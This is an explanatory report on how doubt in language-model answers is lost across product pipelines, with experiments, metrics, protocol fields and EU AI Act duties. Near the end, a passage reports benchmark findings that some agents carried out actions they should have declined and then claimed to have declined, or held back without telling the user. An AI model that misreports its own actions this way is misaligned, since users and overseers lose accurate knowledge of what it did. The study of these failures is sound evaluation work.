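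About a third of the surviving labelled claims were still stored as plain facts. The compressing model could rewrite or delete the labels, so a product that always needs them has to store them where the model can't change them. The benefit was also small when the word limits were looser. Kwon tested only two models from one company, on notes written for the experiment.

### What made the labels work

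The labelled version differed from the aside in several ways at once. It named its parts, put them on separate lines and was 12 characters longer. Kwon separated these differences by testing four more forms, including one that stated the source and certainty in full sentences and one that followed the aside with an irrelevant sentence. This table gives the change in the share of trials that kept the uncertainty, in percentage points:

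| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels to separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Remove the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Expand the unbracketed text into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence after the aside | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Both models did better with labels but not with extra length. The 10.3-point fall may not be real, because a scoring program that didn't use a language model found a rise. Full sentences made a large difference to Haiku and almost none to Sonnet, so a developer should test a format on the model that will compress it.

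Kwon found no clear difference between labelled fields and full sentences such as "This came from last year's website. It is unconfirmed." Uncertainty may therefore survive about as well in plain prose as in labels, provided it isn't put in brackets.

Another advantage of labels is that an ordinary program can check them. Kwon's checker compares each record with its source using three rules. If the source contains a hedge, the certainty field can't be "asserted". If the source names a speaker, the source field can't be empty, and if it gives a date, the date field can't be empty. The checker has to recognise the hedge, so it can miss a rumour stated without one.

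In a small pilot, a program found missing hedges in eight of ten notes and asked the model to restore them in prose. This used 23.4% more input tokens and changed none of the final results, because the next compression removed the restored hedges.

The labelled format worked poorly when sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's claims, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a customer relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. The format had one space for the source, so both sources had to share it. Labels barely helped Sonnet on the seven claims of this kind. Listing each source with its own version of the claim might fix this, but Kwon did not test that.

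### Keeping several answers in play

Language software of the 2000s had a similar problem. It often worked as a pipeline, in which one program analysed a sentence's grammar and another used that analysis to work out who did what to whom. Each program normally passed on only its best guess, so an early mistake could cause more mistakes in later steps. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) had each program pass on a possible analysis drawn at random, in proportion to its probability. They ran the pipeline many times and chose the most common final answer.

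Passing on only the best guess from one step can lead to a worse final answer. Suppose a speech recogniser gives "Sunday" a 40% chance and "Monday" and "Saturday" 30% each. The museum opens at ten on Sunday and at eleven on the other two days. A pipeline that passes on only "Sunday" will answer ten. If it instead samples the day 100 times and passes on each sample, about 60 will lead to eleven, the more likely answer.

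Finkel and colleagues improved results at labelling the roles of words in a sentence and at deciding whether one text implies another. Their method needs no special format, because every sample looks like ordinary output and existing programs can read it. However, the later programs must run once for every sample. A product that keeps only the most common final answer also loses the 60-to-40 split, so it should count how many samples gave each answer and pass on those counts.

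Another approach stores a whole probability distribution as a single value. In programming, a type specifies what a value can be, such as a whole number or a piece of text. *Uncertain⟨T⟩* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) introduced a type for probability distributions. Adding two such values gives a third distribution, and comparing one with a limit gives a probability instead of "yes" or "no".

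The main example is speed measured by a phone's GPS. If a car travels at 57 mph and each location is accurate to 4 metres, measurement error alone gives a simple test for speeds over 60 mph a 32% chance of issuing a ticket. With the new type, a programmer can require a high probability that the car was speeding before issuing a ticket. In a 15-minute walking test, an ordinary program reported a running pace of more than 7 mph for 30 seconds. A program that used the new type, and required only that such a speed be more likely than not, reported it for 4 seconds.

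The phones already supplied an error estimate with each location, but most programmers ignored it. Bornholt and colleagues surveyed 100 popular Windows Phone apps and 100 popular Android apps. Among the Windows apps that used GPS, 5% read the error estimate, and only one, Pizza Hut's, acted on it. Programmers could easily ignore an optional confidence field in an AI product too. The uncertain type makes uncertainty harder to ignore by making it part of the location itself.

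The idea is still in use. *Uncertain⟨T⟩* (2025), a blog post, quotes the programmer Mattt Thompson on bringing it to Apple's Swift language. But the type must be given a probability distribution. An expert can derive one for GPS from the physics of the sensor, whereas a language model's probabilities for two opening times may both be wrong.

### How LProp revises an inherited answer

*LProp* combines a list of alternatives with the model's internal values. It comes from the University of Notre Dame group that argued for passing on internal values in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. The method handles a case where one step has seen some of the evidence and a later step sees the rest:

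1. The first step lists the possible answers and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For open questions, an extra entry called OTHER covers answers missing from the list.
2. It adds 64 numbers to each answer, condensed from the model's internal values. These retain some detail about how the evidence supports that answer.
3. The next step receives the question and this list, but not the first step's evidence.
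4. When new evidence arrives, a small trained program revises the weights, and in some versions the 64 numbers too.
5. The system chooses the answer with the largest weight. Its uncertainty is 1 minus that weight.

The revision first mixes the old weight of each answer with the weight that the new evidence alone would give it, then adjusts the result. If *b* is the old weight, *p* the weight from the new evidence and α the share of trust placed in that evidence, the revised weight is proportional to:

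[(1 − α)*b* + α*p*] × e^ρ

Here ρ is an adjustment for each answer that the program computes from the 64 numbers and the new evidence. Suppose the old weights are 0.7 for ten o'clock and 0.3 for eleven, and the weights based on a newly found page are 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the mixture is 0.45 and 0.55. If ρ is 0 for ten and 0.5 for eleven, the final weights are about 0.33 and 0.67. The system now answers eleven but keeps ten as a serious possibility in case more evidence arrives.

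In a real example from a statistics test, the first step gave option D a weight of 92% and option B 5%. After reading a worked solution, the system raised the weight on B, the correct answer, to 77%, and after a check of that solution, to 87%. The researchers picked this example afterwards to show the method working.

To compare carriers, they ran Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions and changed what the first step passed on. This table gives the number of correct answers:

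| What the next step received | BoolQ (1,000) | StrategyQA (480) | Maths (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First step's own answers* | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Weights only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Summary of the first step's evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| LProp's full list | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

The full list gained 203 correct answers over the first step, compared with 77 for the weights alone. Weights show which answers are being considered but not why, so it is hard to judge what new evidence should change. The written summary gained 168, although it was only 128 tokens long. Most products would probably do better to pass on a short summary, because any language model can read it, while LProp's internal values need special software.

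LProp also got better answer scores than four other ways of tracking uncertainty on both models tested, beating the next-best method by 0.3 to 12.1 percentage points. Three of the other methods only estimate uncertainty, so the researchers added one extra round of reflection to revise the answers. LProp, by contrast, was trained on hundreds or thousands of similar questions.

The fourth alternative to LProp, AUQ, stores the model's confidence and explanations as text and has the model reconsider when its confidence is low. On the BoolQ questions with Qwen3-8B, AUQ averaged 4,733 tokens per question and LProp averaged 578. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, LProp used an average of 61% fewer tokens than AUQ. These counts leave out training, don't translate directly into time or memory, and don't show whether LProp uses fewer resources than the 128-token summary.

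Like the group's earlier proposal, LProp doesn't work with closed models. Changing models may mean retraining its programs, and one model generally can't interpret another's list. LProp also can't recover a correct answer that the first step left off the list. If that step didn't include the possibility that the museum is closed, OTHER can receive some of the weight, but the system can't choose "closed".

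### Tool and agent protocols

Products increasingly connect models to other software through shared protocols, so a standard confidence field in one protocol could serve many products. Neither of the two protocols examined here has such a field, but both let developers add one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets models call outside tools, such as a search engine or a database. Its July 2026 specification, *Tools*, allows a tool to return text, images, audio or structured data, and to mark failures with `isError`. A search that finds only last year's museum hours has worked correctly, so it would return them with `isError` set to false.

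A tool can also attach notes to its content. The Model Context Protocol's schema defines three: the intended audience, the priority and the date of the last change. The date could show that the museum's page is a year old. Priority is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates importance, so a program that treated 0.9 as 90% confidence would misinterpret it.

Developers can define a format for a tool's structured data, and the tool must then follow it. A museum tool could therefore require a certainty value with every opening time:

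```
"required": ["opening_time", "certainty"]
```

This would work well inside one company's product, but another company's software might display the time and ignore the unfamiliar field, as the phone apps ignored the GPS error. A language model reading the same data would probably interpret the word "certainty" correctly, but it might not act on it.

Proposals for new standard notes have concentrated on security. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) listed five, covering trust, sensitive data, governance, secrets and unsafe output. One draft, described in the Model Context Protocol discussion thread *SEP-1862*, includes an attribution field and rules for keeping sensitivity markers across an agent's sessions. A confidence marker would need the same kind of rule, because a standard field doesn't help if the next component can drop it.

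Agent2Agent (A2A) lets separate agents pass tasks to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, dates version 1.0 to March 2026. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists a task's fields as two identifiers, a status, the outputs, the history and a space for custom data. The status records the task's state, a message and a time. The state "completed" means the agent finished, whether or not it found this year's hours.

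Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* explains that an agent can announce support for extra features, so a group of companies could agree on a confidence extension. The extension would have to use words, labels or numbers that every agent could interpret. A copy of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts. This suits companies that want to keep their models private, but it rules out depending on a carrier like LProp's.

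### A record for the museum's opening time

A developer can still build a useful carrier from ordinary labelled fields. Suppose the assistant has found only last year's holiday hours. Its record might be:

```
{
  "claim": "The museum opens at 10:00 on 26 December",
  "source": ["museum website, last year's holiday page"],
  "certainty": "unconfirmed",
  "certainty_about": "this year's holiday hours",
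  "checked_on": "2026-12-05",
  "if_unresolved": "say this and offer the museum's phone number"
}
```

The certainty field accepts only a few values, such as "confirmed", "unconfirmed", "disputed" and "unknown", so software can act on it. The next field records what is in doubt, because the assistant may be sure that it read the page correctly but unsure that the hours still apply. The last field gives later components a way to act on the doubt, which the people in Steyvers' experiments lacked.

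Each component then has a rule to follow:

| Component | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Shorten the claim and leave the other fields alone | "Opens 10:00 on 26 December", with five unchanged fields |
| Form | Never store the time without its certainty | "10:00" and "unconfirmed" in two required boxes |
| Speaker | Give the doubt in the same reply as the time | "It probably opens at ten, but I couldn't confirm this year's holiday hours. Would you like the museum's number?" |

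The safest way to enforce the summariser's rule is to show the model only the claim and have ordinary software reattach the other fields. *Lost in Context Compaction* protected instructions in a similar way. The model could still distort the claim, for example by cutting "on 26 December", which would make a holiday time look like the usual one. The software should check that the date is still there.

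The form's rule is harder to follow when another company controls the form. The Schema.org format, for example, cannot record "unconfirmed" or "unknown". In that case, the product should leave out the holiday entry and use the instruction in `if_unresolved`, which would work much like Google Maps' "Hours might differ" warning.

For the speaker, a fixed sentence with blanks for the time and the doubtful detail is safer than having another model make the reply sound natural, which would add another rewrite.

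No component should be able to change "unconfirmed" to "confirmed" without adding a source, since reprocessing the same record can't provide new evidence. If someone phones the museum and hears "ten", the software updates the source, certainty and date together. If the museum says "eleven", the software keeps both times with their sources and marks the claim "disputed" until someone settles which is right. Keeping a source with each time avoids the single source field that failed in Kwon's test.

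Nobody has tested this exact record. Kwon's results support the labels, and the survey of phone apps is a good reason to require the certainty field, but the components of a real product might still mishandle some of the fields.

### Miscalibrated numbers, lost meanings and cost

The record uses a word for certainty, but a developer may want a number so that software can rank thousands of entries. A model's numbers are often badly calibrated, but using words doesn't solve this, because a model can write "confirmed" with as little basis as "95%".

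A product can correct a number if it has a record of right and wrong answers to similar questions. The researchers behind *LProp* did this for every scoring method in one of their tests. They converted each risk score *s* into a probability of error with the formula:

1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The values of *a* and *b* were fitted using between 103 and 123 questions with known answers. Because *a* is positive, the correction changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the answers. It may stop working when the questions change. For example, a correction fitted to questions about ordinary opening hours may be wrong for questions about public holidays. If there aren't enough checked answers to fit a correction, the product should use the raw number only for ranking.

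Numbers can also lose their meaning when they move between systems. Bornholt and colleagues compared two phones that each drew a circle around their estimated location. The phone with the larger circle was more accurate. Its circle had a 95% chance of containing the true location, while the other phone's had a 68% chance. An app that assumed a smaller circle meant a better reading would choose the less accurate phone.

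A confidence score of 0.8 could be the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed, the model's own estimate, or a checker's score for one source. A product that stores a score should also store what it measures and how it was calculated. Even then, two scores with different definitions aren't comparable until someone has checked both against correct answers. A standard field that accepted any number from 0 to 1 without a definition would make this confusion more common.

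Producing an uncertainty signal can take much more computation than carrying one. Kwon's labelled notes averaged 115 characters, compared with 103 for those with bracketed asides, while measuring agreement among 20 answers takes 20 requests per question. A product can reserve repeated requests for answers where a mistake would matter, and use evidence that takes less computation elsewhere. In the museum example, the assistant found only last year's page, so it can record "unconfirmed" without another model request.

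## Testing where a product loses uncertainty

A team that builds a record like this one can test it by following doubtful answers through the whole product. Xia and colleagues conclude that researchers evaluate uncertainty at a single step far more often than they check what later steps do with it. They add that it is often hard to tell where an uncertainty signal changed or which component used it.

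### Tracing matched pairs

The test needs pairs of items that make the same claim with different certainty, such as "The museum opens at ten on 26 December" and "The museum probably opens at ten on 26 December, but I couldn't confirm this year's hours." A third version can decline to answer. The procedure is:

1. Put each version into the product at the point where the model's answer normally enters.
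2. Save the output after every step.
3. At each step, ask a person or a program which of the two outputs sounds less sure.
4. Repeat this with many pairs, and find the first step where the choices are no better than chance.

One pair might produce this trace:

| After this step | Confident version | Doubtful version |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | "Opens at ten on 26 December" | "Probably opens at ten on 26 December" |
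| Form | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Speaker | "It opens at ten" | "It opens at ten" |

Here the form removed the doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* calls this kind of loss, in which different inputs produce the same output, interface collapse. The trace doesn't show whether the speaker would have kept the doubt, because none reached it. The team should also test each component by giving it a doubtful item directly. Otherwise the team may fix the form and only then discover that the speaker drops hedges too.

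The question in step 3 matters because two outputs can differ for reasons other than uncertainty. For example, a longer answer may produce a longer summary, so a program could tell the two summaries apart by length even if both had lost every hedge. A model's output also varies between runs, so the test should include some pairs of identical items to measure how often outputs differ by chance.

Doubt can also come from a search result or a tool, so a pair can differ in what the search or tool returns. *EARS* (2026) warns that artificially altered questions may not reflect what real users ask, so the team should supplement its invented pairs with doubtful answers from its own logs.

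### Four measures

Matched pairs show where a product loses doubt but not whether the doubt was useful, because the tester decides which items get a hedge. To measure usefulness, the team also needs ordinary questions with known answers. Four measures cover both:

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | Share of hedges and abstentions still present at the end | Whether they kept their strength, and whether the lost ones marked errors |
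| False-mark rate | Share of plain answers that gain a hedge or abstention without cause | Doubts that the product deleted |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the final confidence and the outcome | Whether a bad score comes from poor calibration or poor separation |
| Separation | Chance that a right answer has higher final confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half | Whether the confidence levels are accurate |

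A team needs to measure both the survival rate and the false-mark rate, because a product can get a perfect survival rate by hedging everything and a perfect false-mark rate by deleting every hedge. If a checker adds a warning because it found a conflicting source, the warning has a cause, so it doesn't count as a false mark.

The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. A product that expresses confidence only in words needs a probability for each word before it can be scored, for instance one based on its past accuracy on answers with that label.

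Separation uses the scale from earlier sections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An experiment with coding agents illustrates why calibration can't replace separation. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models estimate the chance that a proposed software fix worked. On 100 tasks, reviewers using GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the fixes worked. When the researchers told the reviewers to look for bugs, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.30.

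The reviewers lowered their confidence by about 11 points for working fixes and 12 for broken ones, but they got no better at finding failures. Separation stayed close to chance, at 0.58 before the instruction and 0.55 after. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same instruction lowered confidence more for broken fixes and raised separation from 0.55 to 0.64, although that difference could be due to chance.

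### A worked audit

Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers and the model marks 200 of them as doubtful. If 45% of the marked answers and 8% of the other 800 are wrong, the marked answers contain 90 errors and the others contain 64. Staff who check every marked answer will find 90 of the 154 errors.

Now suppose a summariser drops 80 of the marks at random. Staff follow the same policy, but only 120 answers still have a mark, and about 54 of those are wrong. For the Brier score, the table assumes that the product treats a marked answer as 55% likely to be right and an unmarked one as 92% likely, which matches the model's original accuracy:

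| | Before the summariser | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 200 | 120 |
| Errors found by checking them | 90 | 54 |
| Error rate among marked answers | 45% | 45% |
| Error rate among unmarked answers | 8% | 11.4% |
| Survival rate | – | 60% |
| False-mark rate | – | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.108 | 0.119 |
| Separation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Staff would have no reason to suspect a problem, because 45% of the answers they check would still be wrong. They would also have 80 fewer answers to check. If they instead checked 80 unmarked answers chosen at random, they would find about nine more errors, for a total of 63 instead of 90.

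The change in the Brier score is also larger than it looks. A product that gave every answer the same confidence, 84.6%, would score 0.130. The model's marks improved on that by 0.022, and the summariser removed half of the improvement. A team should therefore compare its Brier score with this kind of baseline.

The number of errors staff miss depends on which answers lose their marks, as well as on the 60% survival rate. Staff would still find all 90 errors if the summariser dropped marks only from right answers, but they would find just 10 if it dropped them only from wrong answers. The team has to know which answers were right to tell these cases apart.

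### Evaluations of whole products and runs

Testing the model alone can't reveal this loss, because the test ends before the summariser starts. The model's marks would have a separation of 0.73 whether the summariser kept all of them or none. Testing the product's accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the summariser changed no opening times, so 846 of the 1,000 answers are right whether or not it kept the marks.

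Other parts of a product can change the model's confidence itself. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, working alone, with a tool, and after training to use the tool. This table gives its average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong:

| Questions | Tool | Model alone | With tool | Trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
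| NQ (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Running code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. The last column also reflects extra training, and larger models may behave differently. Even so, a team can't assume that a model's calibration will stay the same once it has tools.

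A team also can't test each step separately and combine the results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that every step of an agent's run can be well calibrated while confidence in the whole run is not, because errors at different steps are related. They propose measuring calibration at checkpoints during the run. In their tests of four models, on runs of up to 50 steps, averaging the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late. For example, suppose an agent always states 70% confidence, but runs measured at early checkpoints succeed 80% of the time and runs measured at late ones succeed 60% of the time, perhaps because only the harder runs last that long. If there are equal numbers of early and late measurements, the average success rate is 70% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated.

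Several evaluations from 2026 cover complete agent runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, and asked each agent to rate its confidence when it finished. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Separation, or how well the ratings distinguished successes from failures, had generally improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

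Their study also shows how a faulty answer key can distort an audit. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, calibration improved, because some confident, correct work had been marked wrong. They tested each kind of task with only one set of surrounding software, and acknowledge that other software could give different results.

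For abstention, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the paired procedure. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in which one change to the request, the tools or the data makes it wrong to proceed. In one pair, an agent must write a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but in the altered version an official register gives the year as 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the original task and declines or asks for clarification on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. *AbstentionBench*, by contrast, tests single replies and focuses on the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model could get a perfect score on that measure by declining everything.

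The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. When the warning sign appeared only during the task and agents failed to abstain, they had already seen the sign in a tool's output 74% of the time. Better retrieval would not have helped in those cases, because the model already had the evidence.

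The researchers checked what agents did as well as what they wrote. In 2.6% of the attempts at tasks that agents should have declined, the agent went ahead and then claimed to have declined, so a test based only on the final reply could have counted a harmful action as a success. In another 17.8%, the agent held back without telling the user. The benchmark's definition of abstention includes stopping because an action is too risky, as well as stopping for lack of knowledge.

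These tests end with the agent's own reply or confidence rating, so a product that then shortens the reply or reads it aloud needs a separate test of those steps. *DualStake* (2026) notes that there is little work on calibration in deep research agents, which search repeatedly before answering. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) points out that open-ended reports have no answer key against which to measure calibration. Matched pairs would still work for these reports, because testing whether a doubt survives doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true.

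### When a model can judge certainty

A program can check whether a labelled field still contains "unconfirmed", but a person or a model has to read free text. A model is fast and can work well on simple hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) combined several model judges and found that their combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings of common hedging phrases.

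Model judges are more reliable for averages than for single texts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings with people's ratings of other traits, such as how guarded or deferential a reply was. Correlations for single replies ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, but agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged each model's scores. A team could therefore trust a judge more to compare two versions of a summariser than to decide whether to reject a single summary.

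Even an average can mislead when losses are rare. Suppose a judge detects 90% of lost hedges but also reports a loss in 10% of cases where the hedge survived. If a summariser drops 10 of 200 hedges, the judge will report about 28 losses, of which 19 are false alarms. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

true share lost = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

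Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. The formula doesn't identify which 10 hedges were lost, and the team first needs human annotators to measure the two error rates.

The annotators should label a sample of the product's own text, because a judge that recognizes "probably" as a sign of uncertainty may miss "I could only find last year's page". *MetaFaith* compared combinations of judge and scoring instructions with human ratings before choosing one. The team should repeat the check if it changes the judge or the instructions. People are also needed for long documents, where the judge in *From 'May' to 'Is'* has had only a basic check, and for individual decisions with serious consequences. Several people should rate each text, since readers often disagree about how certain a text sounds.

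A judge may also rate a statement's certainty using facts it has learned instead of the statement's wording. For example, it may rate "The museum may open at ten" as certain because it has learned the museum's hours. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used statements about the everyday lives of named people, which no judge could verify, to test for sensitivity to hedges. It also helps to have separate judges score certainty and correctness, because some model judges give correct answers lower scores when they contain a hedge.

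### What providers must disclose under the EU AI Act

An organisation that buys an AI product usually can't run these tests on each component, so it depends on what the seller discloses. In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market (the provider) must tell the organisation that uses it (the deployer). High-risk systems include some that assess people's creditworthiness, but almost certainly not an assistant that gives museum opening hours.

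Article 13 does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amending law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

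Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, so providers have no official standard for measuring accuracy. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) argues that useful general criteria are inherently hard to write because the Act covers so many techniques and uses.

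The provider's instructions must state the accuracy of the system as a whole, the metrics used, and the system's limitations. In the worked audit, a provider could truthfully report 84.6% accuracy both before and after the summariser deleted 80 warnings, so the deployer would see no change.

Article 13 also requires enough transparency for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not explicitly require a confidence score or hedge on individual answers. A deployer could argue that it still calls for a warning on each doubtful answer, since it is hard to use an answer appropriately without knowing it is a guess. The article governs what the provider tells the deployer, not what the deployer tells the person who reads the answer.

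As Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the article also requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. If the logs include the output of each step, a deployer auditing the product could use them to find the step where a warning was lost. A provider could also go further than the article explicitly requires and publish figures for the finished product, such as "We flag 12% of answers as doubtful. About 45% of flagged answers and 11% of the others are wrong."
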